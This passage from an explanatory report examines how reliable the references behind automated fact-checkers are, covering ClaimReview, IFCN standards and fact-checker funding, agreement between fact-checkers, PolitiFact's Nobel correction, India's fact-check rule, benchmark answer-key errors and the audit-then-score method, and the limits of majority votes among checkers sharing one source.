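Programs that read verdicts off Google's results page lost them, but those that queried Google's database did not. In August 2026 Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still documented a service that lets programs search the same records as Fact Check Explorer, the company's search page for fact-checks. The code also remains on the publishers' pages, and anyone can collect it because the format is open.

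The larger risk is that publishers stop adding the code. They add it voluntarily, and the display in search results was a large part of their reward. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted about 40,500 tagged articles in the first five months of 2024 and 38,000 in the same months of 2025. Google's announcement came later, so it can't explain the fall, but it gives publishers less reason to add the code. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, wants fact-checkers to keep tagging and not to leave technology companies with the only database of their work. Some fact-checkers already use the tags to supply chatbots with information.

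### The code and its assessors

Developers who want to use published verdicts have to decide whose to accept, and a common shortcut is to accept those from organizations that have signed the IFCN's code. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* contains 31 criteria. Signatories must apply the same standard to every speaker, and must check the key parts of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. They must link to their evidence so that readers can repeat the work. Independent organizations must also name every funder that supplies 5% or more of their revenue.

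To join, an organization pays $200, which pays for an outside assessor with expertise in journalism or a related field in its region. The IFCN's *Application process for the IFCN code of principles* explains that the assessor can ask for changes before recommending approval or rejection, and that the network's advisory board then votes. Signatories reapply every year, or every second year once they have passed five times. Anyone can complain about a signatory. IFCN staff review complaints and pass those with merit to an assessor.

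For her review of PolitiFact, Susca read a dozen fact-checks from the previous few months, all in English. She found PolitiFact compliant on every criterion but raised two concerns. PolitiFact hadn't explained how much it earned from its partnerships with Meta and ByteDance, then TikTok's owner, and readers needed too many clicks to find its corrections policy.

To show that it treats the parties fairly, PolitiFact submitted ten fact-checks, five of Democrats and five of Republicans. Because PolitiFact picked them itself, they can show that it sometimes criticizes both parties, but not how it usually chooses what to check. Assessors also don't redo the research behind a representative sample of verdicts, so a signatory's badge is evidence of good procedure but doesn't measure how often its verdicts are wrong. The IFCN has a potential conflict of interest in judging PolitiFact, because Poynter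 owns PolitiFact and houses the IFCN, and the IFCN's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, used to edit PolitiFact. The outside assessor partly guards against this, but the IFCN's own board casts the final vote.

### What a corrections policy requires

Signatories must publish an easy-to-find corrections policy that explains how they handle major mistakes, especially those that change a verdict. When they receive credible evidence of an error, they must correct it openly and try to ensure that people who saw the original also see the correction.

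PolitiFact handles corrections according to how serious the error is. If an error changes the rating or general thrust of a fact-check, editors put a notice at the top and link to an archived copy of the old version. For smaller factual errors, they put the notice at the bottom, and they fix typos without a notice. In June 2023, for example, they corrected a fact-check that said Donald Trump had a conversation at Mar-a-Lago when he had it at his club in New Jersey.

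These rules protect human readers better than they protect programs. A publisher can edit its ClaimReview record through Google's service, but a developer who downloaded the records last year still has the old rating. The developer has to download the records again, or at least check for changes, because the publisher doesn't know who holds copies.

### Who pays for the verdicts

The IFCN surveyed its signatories in February 2026, and 141 organizations in 71 countries replied, or 77.5% of the membership. Some of the results in the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) bear on what fact-checkers can afford to check and what they choose:

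| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of income from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share from Meta's fact-checking program | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share from TikTok's program | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organizations that check mostly political claims | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| Organizations that check mostly nonpolitical online falsehoods | 31.4% | 24.1% |
| Organizations that checked any claims about climate science | 75.2% | 55.5% |

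The income figures need some caution because the three averages for 2024 already add up to more than 100%, and the full list for 2025 adds up to about 128%. Perhaps each line's average excludes organizations that left it blank, which would make every share too high. The fall in Meta's share is more reliable than the share itself, provided the IFCN calculated both years the same way.

Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program in January 2025 but kept paying fact-checkers in other countries. Of the 137 organizations that described their finances, 67.2% called themselves vulnerable and another 8.8% said they were in crisis. More than half depended on a single source for at least half of their income.

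Most fact-checking organizations have survived so far. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that Adair directs, counts fact-checking projects whether or not they have signed the code. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 10 projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, the first time closures had outnumbered openings three to one. On 1 June 2026, 437 projects were active, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but more than twice as many as ten years earlier. The Washington Post dropped its Fact Checker column after Kessler left in July 2025, and the Irish-based Logically Facts closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

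AI companies contribute very little. Only 2.9% of the surveyed organizations, about four of them, had a formal agreement with one. But 96.4% put no fact-checks behind a paywall, and 62.8% didn't block AI companies' programs from copying their pages. Holan told the fact-checkers' annual conference in June that AI-generated summaries were undercutting their business (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*).

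### How one payer can shape the choice of claims

Meta paid fact-checking partners to rate posts on its own platforms, but exempted politicians' posts from the program. Among 85 organizations that answered a question about the program, 37.7% got more than half of their 2025 revenue from it. This gave them a reason to check viral Facebook hoaxes instead of ministers' speeches or rumours on Telegram.

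The code does little to stop funders from influencing which claims get checked. It forbids them to influence a fact-checker's conclusions, and it requires signatories to choose claims mainly by reach and importance. But a Facebook hoax can have enormous reach, so an organization could follow every rule and still check mostly the claims Meta pays it to check.

The survey fits this account. As Meta's share of income fell, fewer organizations focused on nonpolitical online falsehoods and more focused on politics. But the news also changed between the two years, and the set of organizations that replied may have changed too. In 2025, 78.1% of organizations named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of the falsehoods they dealt with. This may be because falsehoods spread there or because Meta pays people to look for them there.

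These choices affect any automated checker that relies on published verdicts. Even if every verdict is correct, its reference may cover many Facebook hoaxes and few claims about climate science. When the checker finds no record of a claim, it can't determine whether fact-checkers found the claim too dull to check or nobody would pay for the work.

Kessler has warned fact-checkers against depending on "the whims of one entity", according to Vera Files' *Global fact checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*. In October 2025 Full Fact (2025) announced that it had lost Google's support, worth more than £1 million the previous year. Full Fact had publicly criticized Google over ClaimReview four months earlier. There is no evidence that the criticism caused the cut, but Full Fact got a third of its income from technology companies, and an organization in that position has a lot to lose by checking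 claims that embarrass its funders.

### How often fact-checkers agree

A developer has more reason to trust a verdict that two organizations reached independently. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact's and The Washington Post's fact-checks of statements that Trump made as president. The Post had checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. The two agreed moderately on how deceptive the statements were and almost completely on whether they were true or false.

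The overlap is unusually high because of whom the researchers chose. The Post's database of Trump's false and misleading claims grew to more than 30,000 entries. PolitiFact checked far fewer, so its checks would cover only a tiny share of the Post's list. In 2023, Sian Lee and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University found much less overlap between PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that began by investigating urban legends. They compared about 22,000 articles and found only 749 matching claims. If each match involves one article from each site, about 93% of the articles had no counterpart, and a developer who required two verdicts would have to discard them.

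On the 749 claims, only one pair of verdicts conflicted after the researchers allowed for minor differences in ratings. That is impressive, although agreement is easier to reach when most of the verdicts are negative, as they tend to be when journalists choose statements that sound wrong. If two organizations each rated 95% of the same statements false, but picked those statements at random, they would still agree on

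0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of them. Agreement on nearly every claim is better than that. It still doesn't prove the verdicts right, since both organizations may have relied on the same expert or the same government table.

Fact-checkers agree less when researchers compare their exact ratings. The gun control activist Shannon Watts said it was harder to buy Sudafed, a cold medicine, than an AR-15 rifle in Maine. PolitiFact found that this was probably true of unlicensed gun sellers but in most ways untrue of licensed dealers, and rated it Half True. Another fact-checker could accept those findings and choose Mostly False. The Post used a scale of one to four "Pinocchios", which has no exact equivalent of Half True.

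An automated checker with only two verdicts, "supported" and "unsupported", has to treat a Half True rating as one or the other. Two developers could therefore build different references from the same fact-checks. Splitting Watts's claim into one about licensed dealers and one about unlicensed sellers would be safer, but someone has to read the article to do that, because the ClaimReview record contains only the rating.

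### The charge of partisan selection

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created" (quoted in UTS, 2025). Meta replaced its American fact-checking partners with notes written by users, as on X.

PolitiFact's own account of how it chooses claims gives critics some grounds for objection. Its journalists ask whether a statement is significant, likely to spread and possible to verify, but also whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong. Whether a statement sounds wrong to them depends partly on what they already believe. They try to check both main parties "without keeping count", and more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly mislead.

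Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, replied to such criticism while still at PolitiFact. She argued that its journalists follow inaccurate statements, whichever party makes them, that a party that makes more of them will get more negative ratings, and that forcing the totals to match would be a distortion. She also pointed to its published corrections and its negative ratings of prominent Democrats, including Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders.

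As with Wikipedia's source ratings, the totals alone can't settle the question. Suppose politicians in two parties each make 100 false statements in a year. If journalists notice 40 from one party and 20 from the other, the first party appears twice as dishonest, even if all 60 verdicts are correct. A checker that uses these verdicts would catch 40% of the first party's falsehoods when a model repeats them, but only 20% of the second's. To measure this bias, researchers would have to draw statements at random from both parties and see which ones fact-checkers had missed. The studies of agreement can't detect it, because they cover only claims that both organizations chose.

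Adding conservative fact-checking organizations might help, since their staff would find different statements suspicious, but the number of these organizations has fallen. The Daily Caller stopped updating its fact-checking site in April 2025. The Dispatch has published almost nothing in its fact-check section since October 2025, though its editor hopes to resume.

Some critics now accuse fact-checkers of censorship, a stronger charge than bias. Molloy (2026), in *Ten Years After “Post-Truth,” Fact-Checking Is “Censorship”*, quotes a December 2025 memo in which the State Department told officials reviewing skilled-worker visa applications to look for evidence of involvement in "censorship". The IFCN objected that such restrictions target fact-checkers. Under Meta's program, fact-checkers rated posts and Meta decided how widely to show them, so the complaint about suppressed speech is at least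 partly about Meta.

### PolitiFact and the Nobel Prize

In November 2025, Tuquero (2025) reviewed the new encyclopedia for PolitiFact in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*. One article was copied from Wikipedia, but Grok had added that physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony. Tuquero wrote that this appeared to be wrong, because the prize for medicine had come first in recent years.

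Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy expert, writes in *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough* that he wanted to use the sentence to teach students about AI errors. To find out what kind of error it was, he checked it with Deep Background, a 3,500-word set of instructions he had written for commercial language models, running on a paid version of Claude. Claude replied that Grokipedia was right and linked to the programme of the 2024 ceremony.

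Caulfield then had the model test its own answer. It found that the committees announce medicine first in October, but the ceremony in December starts with physics. When he asked it to investigate PolitiFact's version, it explained the contradiction in the same way. He then looked up each award in a video of the ceremony, and physics came first. PolitiFact confirmed this with the Nobel Foundation's staff, removed the passage on 5 December, 23 days after publication, and added a correction at the bottom of the article.

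Caulfield suspects that the journalist read "presented" as "announced" and then searched for the announcement schedule, though he stresses that he has no inside knowledge. That schedule is accurate, but it covers announcements rather than presentations, so it would have confirmed the misreading. An automated checker that writes its own search queries can make the same mistake, even with a perfect reference. When Caulfield tried Google's AI Mode, the free version mixed up the two orders, while the paid version answered correctly.

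This case shows that a model can be useful for checking the fact-checkers, particularly if someone asks it to argue against its first answer. But one case isn't enough to show that AI is more accurate than professional fact-checkers, especially since Caulfield has checked thousands of claims, spent months on his instructions and watched the video himself.

The mistake had already spread from PolitiFact to a post by another writer, Stephen Harrison, where Caulfield first saw it. By then the sentence had disappeared from Grokipedia, which had no public edit history showing when it was removed. A program still using a November copy of PolitiFact's article would flag the true sentence.

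### Who may hold the role: the Indian case

In April 2023 India's government gave itself the power to set up an official fact-check unit that could label online content about "any business of the Central Government" as fake, false or misleading. A platform that left labeled content up risked losing its legal protection from liability for what its users post.

The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. The government argued that it was best placed to know the facts about its own business and that the rule didn't touch opinion or satire. Two judges disagreed with each other in January 2024. In March the government gave the role to a unit of its Press Information Bureau, and the Supreme Court suspended the decision a day later. A third High Court judge, A. S. Chandurkar, then sided with the challengers, finding that the rule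 violated the constitutional rights to equality and free speech and that the words "fake, false or misleading" were too vague. The court struck the rule down in September 2024.

The government's claim to better knowledge had some merit, because a ministry's records, like the CDC's schedule, are often the best evidence of its own decisions. But a reporter who accuses a ministry of hiding deaths is disputing those records. Under the rule, an arm of the accused government would have judged the accusation, and its verdict would have carried the threat of legal action.

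The IFCN's code excludes any organization if a state, party or politician controls its editorial work. It allows state funding if an assessor finds a clear separation between the money and the editing. The code has no equivalent ban on fact-checkers that depend on a technology company, even when they check claims about that company's products.

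## Expert answer keys: the DeepFact experiment

To measure how often a fact-checker is right, a developer has to compare its verdicts with a reference answer key. Usually experts create the key by labeling a few hundred claims as supported or unsupported, and the checker's score is the share of claims it labels the same way. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that developers often build new benchmarks (standard tests for AI) from older ones and copy the wrong labels along with the right ones.

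### How a wrong label hurts the better checker

Suppose an answer key has 1,000 claims and 67 wrong labels. A perfect checker disagrees with all 67 and scores 93.3%. A weaker checker makes the same 67 mistakes as the experts, plus 40 of its own. It is right on 893 claims but agrees with the key on 960, so it scores 96% and ranks above the perfect one. If the weaker checker's errors were independent of the key's, the wrong labels would narrow the gap between the two scores but wouldn't normally reverse their order. The order reverses when a checker tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, perhaps because it learned from similar labels.

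Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 claims from 14 tests of fact-checkers and had four language models check them. Where a model disagreed with the label, other models judged its reasoning, and the researchers read the 344 claims that passed this screening. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all the claims) and 159 claims too ambiguous to label (9.1%). Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved OpenAI's o1 up to second place and dropped MiniCheck, a much smaller specialized checker, from second to fifth.

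The new ranking may be a little unfair to MiniCheck. Only the four language models could flag a label for review, so a wrong label that only MiniCheck spotted would have stayed in the key. The researchers left those four out of the ranking to limit this bias. But the models that overtook MiniCheck are also general-purpose language models and probably make similar judgments to those four.

### Physics tests with wrong answers

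Wrong labels, like other reference errors, matter most for the best models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that on ImageNet-Hard, a test of image recognition, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models fell on images flagged as mislabelled. Land uses the same effect to find bad labels by looking for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones do. Of the questions this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

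In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. On four of them, they reviewed the 250 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They attributed 143 of these failures to the question or its answer key, 95 to the grading program and only 12 to the model. In one case, the program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same value.

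The corrected scores need careful interpretation. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model had failed all 86 in an earlier run. If it also failed them all in the run that gave 47.3%, removing them alone would have raised the score to about 82%. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but nobody reviewed the questions the model had passed, and some of its wrong answers could have matched wrong keys. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of materials, is more reliable because the experts reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers. They repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

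Even specialists who write problems in their own field make such mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) presents 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers had not appeared anywhere. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

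This is strong evidence that Astra was right, because the specialists had no reason to favour it and the answers were numbers that are hard to guess. But again, only disagreements prompted a second look. If a specialist and Astra had both relied on the same mistaken formula in a published paper, the answer would still count as correct.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

Chandra and colleagues corrected their answer key informally. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, March 2026), by a team from Amazon, Duke University and Boston University, proposes a regular procedure for making such corrections. It focuses on deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI system writes after searching and reading many sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult claim can take hours to check.

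The researchers first measured how well specialists check AI-written reports unaided. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. They preferred students to professors because senior researchers in a pilot often knew less about the fine details. Each specialist wrote six research questions, received reports on them from three AI systems, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The final test set has 15 such reports, so there were probably only five specialists.

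The specialists labelled about 40 sentences per report, mostly those that were important to its argument or that a program had flagged as possibly wrong. They marked each one as supported, inconclusive or contradicted, and one bad part was enough to fail the whole sentence.

Some of the sentences were hidden tests to which the researchers already knew the answers, and the specialists had to do well on them to get full pay. The researchers planned for these tests to make up 25% of the items, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. The final set of 621 claims included 143 hidden tests, slightly below the planned share, and 120 of those were false.

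To make the false claims, the researchers altered real sentences. In one report, they changed the share of bacterial cells with resistance genes in typical soils affected by humans from about one in 1,000 to one in 300. In another sentence, which credited two findings to two papers, they swapped the papers. A specialist would have to open the papers to notice. For the supported claims, the researchers chose narrow statements with a citation and confirmed that the cited source backed them.

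The specialists labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Marking every hidden claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of them were false. The specialists made 56 errors, so even if they wrongly rejected all 23 true claims, they must have accepted at least 33 false ones. The hidden answers seem sound, since the specialists saw them about a month later and agreed with 99.3%.

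### Audit first, then score

Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody should treat labels made this way as final. In their procedure, called audit-then-score, each entry in a given version of the answer key contains a claim, the report it came from, a label, and a written rationale for that label. A new checker, the challenger, reads every claim and gives its own label and rationale.

If the two labels match, the entry stays as it is. If they differ, the challenger submits its evidence, and an auditor compares the two rationales. The auditor can be a human expert or another program, and accepts the challenge only if the new rationale has better evidence or reasoning. The accepted challenges form the set

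ΔBₜ = {(c, d, ŷ, ρ̂) : ŷ ≠ y and Aₜ(ρ̂, ρ) = accept},

where *Aₜ* is the auditor's decision. The next version of the key is

Bₜ₊₁ = Bₜ ⊕ ΔBₜ.

The symbol ⊕ means that the new label and rationale replace the old ones for the claims in ΔBₜ and every other entry stays the same. The challenger is scored only after this update, against *Bₜ₊₁*. A score therefore means little without the version number, and comparing an old result with a new one requires scoring both against the same version.

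Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an auditor comparing two concrete rationales has an easier task than an expert starting from scratch, who has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment alone.

### One disputed claim

SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". The researchers reviewed this claim outside the main experiment, but it shows how the rule would work.

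The existing label is "supported", based on a Swedish study of about 1,600 women with breast cancer and 1,500 without, which found no convincing link between common variants of the CHEK2 gene and the disease. The challenger is the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval. Its output is "unsupported", on the grounds that geneticists regard CHEK2 as a breast cancer gene because certain rare variants raise the risk.

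An auditor comparing the two would see that the Swedish study covers less than the claim. The study even reports that one rare variant was about twice as common among the patients, though there were so few carriers that the difference could be chance (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio 0.99 to 5.15). The expert who reviewed the dispute agreed with the checker, so under the rule the label becomes "unsupported" in the next version. A checker that answered "unsupported" would lose a point under the old version and gain one under the new, and the reverse is true for a checker that agreed with the old label. The rule changes only the label and rationale, so it can't make the claim more precise, for example by adding "common variants of".

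DeepFact-Eval disagreed with SciFact's labels on 29 of 188 claims. In 12 of these, the evidence stored with the claim didn't justify the label. Experts resolved ten of the other 17 and sided with the checker in four of those. Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's real accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, not 84.6%. This estimate is probably too high, because it counts all 12 poorly justified labels as wrong, and a label can be right even if its stated evidence is weak.

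### From 60.8% to 90.9%

In the main experiment, the specialists' unaided labels formed the first version of the key. The same specialists then audited three AI agents in turn.

| Round | Agent under audit | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, running on GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
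| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85–86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The specialists reached the final figure of 130 of 143 after three audits, since the researchers' "four rounds" include the unaided one. The final gain, from round 2 to round 3, is unlikely to be due to a few unusual reports. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 15 reports, the 95% confidence interval for that gain was 1.4 to 7.9 percentage points.

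The work took more than 400 hours, most of them spent on the first labels. A maintainer with less money could skip some disputes. In a simulation, auditing a random three-quarters of them in each round still gave 89.5% by the end, but auditing a quarter gave only 76.2%.

### Can a wrong rationale persuade an expert?

An auditor who reads a confident explanation with citations may accept it even when it is wrong. The researchers told the specialists that both they and the agents made mistakes, and didn't tell them how good each agent was. They also tracked what happened to each hidden claim. Converted from percentages to claims, their figures match the result of the first audit:

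| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 64 |
| wrong | right | right | 32 |
| right | wrong | right | 19 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 16 |

The agents misled the specialists on 2.8% of the hidden claims, but they could do so only in the 23 cases where the agent was wrong and the specialist had been right. The specialists deferred to the agent in four of those cases, or 17%. In the 40 cases where the agent was right and the specialist had been wrong, the specialists accepted the correction 32 times.

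On balance, auditing raised the specialists' accuracy to 80.4%, higher than they or the agent had scored alone. The agent alone was right on 104 claims, so a specialist who accepted all its verdicts would have scored 72.7%. Auditing could not correct the 16 claims that both had got wrong, because a checker that agrees with a wrong label raises no dispute to audit.

The rate could be higher on ordinary claims, where an error can be harder to trace than an altered number. One report said that some researchers had proposed training special programs to judge long texts. DeepFact-Eval marked the sentence as supported because a published paper says that an earlier study had proposed such a program. A human checked the earlier study and found that it had used existing language models as judges. An auditor who read only DeepFact-Eval's rationale would have found an accurate account of a real paper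 and might have missed the error.

### What the hidden claims leave out

To measure accuracy, the researchers had to choose hidden claims with a clear answer, but many sentences in research reports don't have one. For example, a report on construction scheduling called reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) the most promising approach for unpredictable conditions. The human verdict was "inconclusive", because recent reviews praise the method but don't establish that it is better than the alternatives. The 90.9% figure doesn't measure how well the procedure settles claims like this.

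About 84% of the hidden claims were false, compared with 27% of the test set once the altered sentences are left out. If the audits made the specialists more suspicious of every claim, their score on the hidden claims would therefore rise, even if they also began to reject more true sentences.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from auditing, because each round used a stronger agent and the specialists reviewed the same claims every time. To separate these effects, a study would need one group that rechecked its own labels without an agent and another that audited the same agent three times. Huang and colleagues see the dependence on better agents as part of the method, since an auditor can only choose between the rationales presented, and new evidence has to come from a new challenger.

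Letting checkers challenge the answer key also complicates their ranking. Running on GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the finished key, ahead of 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best of the older checkers, a group that includes SAFE. But DeepFact-Eval had been the challenger in two of the three audits, which had already moved many labels towards its verdicts where it made a good case. Most of its rivals never had the chance to challenge a label. SmolAgents did in the first audit but scored only 68.8%, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

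### Agents as auditors

Human experts are expensive, so the researchers also had the three agents audit one another. In every pairing, the labels were more accurate on the hidden claims after the audit than before. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing. However, all three agents ran on OpenAI models, two of them on the same one, so they may make the same mistakes, as Grok may when it reviews its own suggestions.

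In another test, a label changed only if a human and an agent both approved. This raised accuracy from 86% to 88% in the second audit and lowered it from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third. The drop in the third audit is one claim out of 143, so the test doesn't show whether the stricter rule is better.

Huang and colleagues plan to use mainly agents for future audits. They acknowledge that the key could drift towards the reasoning style of the agents that maintain it. As safeguards, they propose to keep measuring accuracy on the hidden claims and to bring experts back once updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. The full benchmark has 944 claims, so agents could change 47 verdicts before experts had to return. Testing on the hidden claims would catch an agent that had started to accept altered numbers or swapped citations, but not one that gradually changed "inconclusive" to "supported"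 on claims like the one about reinforcement learning.

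## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The faults in the eight cases differ greatly in size. PolitiFact got one sentence wrong, while administrators slanted hundreds of articles on the Croatian Wikipedia. But each case has a maintainer, a fault, people who noticed the fault and some attempt to repair it, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Reference | Maintainer | Fault | Time until widely recognized | Who noticed | Repair |
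|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | volunteers | articles contradict each other | up to 24 years (first systematic estimate in 2025) | university researchers | editors fix contradictions one at a time |
| Croatian Wikipedia | a group of administrators | slanted history | at least two years (front-page news in 2013) | other editors, then newspapers | volunteers from other editions banned the leader in 2020 |
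| Grokipedia | a language model run by SpaceXAI | articles stopped changing | just over three months | frequent contributors, then two researchers | updates resumed after five months |
| Web search results | site owners and search companies | chatbots cite propaganda pages | about a year after French officials exposed the network | researchers and NewsGuard | partial, through blocking and better pages |
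| Clinical guidelines | expert panels | advice goes out of date | often years, until the next review | mostly the panels | a new edition |
| US vaccine advice | the CDC, under the health secretary | rewritten advice and a misleading page on autism | days | doctors, autism organizations, a senator | a judge blocked the changes to the schedule |
| Published fact-checks | PolitiFact's journalists and editors | a true sentence described as apparently wrong | at most 23 days | an outside expert using an AI model | a published correction |
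| DeepFact's answer key | specialists and the researchers who hired them | wrong labels on 39% of hidden test claims | found during the experiment | the researchers | four audit-then-score rounds, the first of them unaided labelling |

### Who noticed, and who could act

In six of the eight cases, people outside the group that controlled the text drew attention to the fault. The exceptions are the clinical guidelines and DeepFact, where the maintainers had planned to look for errors. Outsiders may account for so many of the cases partly because people rarely write about mistakes that maintainers find and fix before anyone complains.

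The dates in the table only partly fit the expectation that public records speed up discovery. DiResta and Robertson quote an analysis in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, which argues that Wikipedia's openness "renders bias visible and contestable". Yet the Croatian page histories were public all along, and the scandal still took years to reach the front page. Grokipedia's log was unreliable, but within weeks of the freeze people were complaining on Reddit and X that their suggestions were piling up.

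How easily an outsider can recognize the fault seems to matter more. Anyone could see that Grokipedia's queue had stopped, and thousands of doctors could judge the CDC's page on autism. A reader needed to know both the language and the history to recognize the Croatian distortions. The public record became useful later as proof of which administrator had protected which sentence.

How quickly a source was corrected depended on who judged the complaint. PolitiFact's editors had made an honest mistake and had a policy for correcting it. The Croatian administrators were judging complaints about themselves, as the US health department does when someone challenges its web pages. Kharazian and colleagues compare the Croatian case to state capture, in which an interest group takes control of government for its own ends. They also cite the media scholar Nathan Schneider, who argues that the software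 of online communities encourages an "implicit feudalism" because it gives a few users power over everyone else.

A quick correction isn't always reassuring. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how Grok agreed to delete a falsehood after considering a Justice Department press release and a post on Savage's own blog. The deletion was right, but a model that accepts an interested party's blog as evidence might also accept it as support for a wrong change.

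### What eight failures can't measure

Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often references fail. Administrators captured one of the four Wikipedias that Kharazian and colleagues considered, but the researchers chose those editions to explain a capture they already knew about, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of all editions are at risk. Failure rates have to come from samples chosen without knowing the outcome, such as the 700 random Wikipedia claims that the Stanford team checked for contradictions.

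The detection times have a similar bias. Faults that nobody has noticed yet can't be listed, so the slowest discoveries are missing. A fairer comparison would start with a hundred well-documented events, such as share sales and changes of government, instead of known failures, and record how long each reference takes to include them. That would measure staleness well, but it would reveal little about capture or bias.

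### Many checkers, one reference

All these faults have the same consequence for automated fact-checkers. Even if developers build five checkers on five different models and take a majority vote, all five receive the same errors when they use the same page.

A vote seems safer because of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each juror is right more often than not, and the jurors vote independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that most juries aren't independent in this sense, because each additional juror would need a new piece of evidence, and real jurors all see the same evidence in court. Misleading evidence, such as an innocent person's hair blown to the crime scene by the wind, therefore reaches every juror.

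They illustrate the dependence with a thought experiment. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. If the votes were independent, the first ten would give you no information about the eleventh.

In the simplest version of their model, the evidence points to the truth with probability *q*, and each juror interprets it as an ideal observer would with probability *p*. The jurors make their mistakes of interpretation independently. If *M* is the probability that a majority interprets the evidence ideally, the probability of a correct verdict is

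qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

The second term covers juries that reach the right verdict by misreading misleading evidence. As the jury grows, *M* approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches *q*. Adding jurors therefore raises accuracy only up to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Now suppose a reference is right about 95% of claims, and each checker reads it correctly 90% of the time. One checker gives the right verdict with probability

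0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%.

For five checkers, the probability that at least three read the page correctly is

M = 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 99.1%,

so a majority of five is right 94.2% of the time. If each of the five had its own independent reference of the same quality, each would be right 86% of the time and their errors would be independent. Putting 0.86 in place of 0.9 in the last formula gives 97.8%.

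| Checkers voting | All share one reference | Each has an independent reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 94.97% | 99.8% |

Unanimous agreement doesn't overcome the limit either. If half of the claims are true and all five checkers approve one using the same reference, the probability that it is true is still 95%. With independent references, it would be 99.99%. Someone who needs to be 99% sure can't reach that level by adding checkers that use the same reference.

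These figures assume that every claim is either true or false, and that the reference covers every claim and is equally reliable on true and false ones. They also assume that the checkers are equally skilled and misread pages independently, and that a misreading always produces the opposite verdict. Dietrich and List also prove the limit for evidence that is easier to interpret in some cases than in others. The right-hand column also assumes that the references make errors independently of one another. Both independence assumptions are doubtful in practice.

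### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested something very close to a checker's reading step. Nine models from seven developers each read a short text and decided whether it supported a second statement, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

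k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

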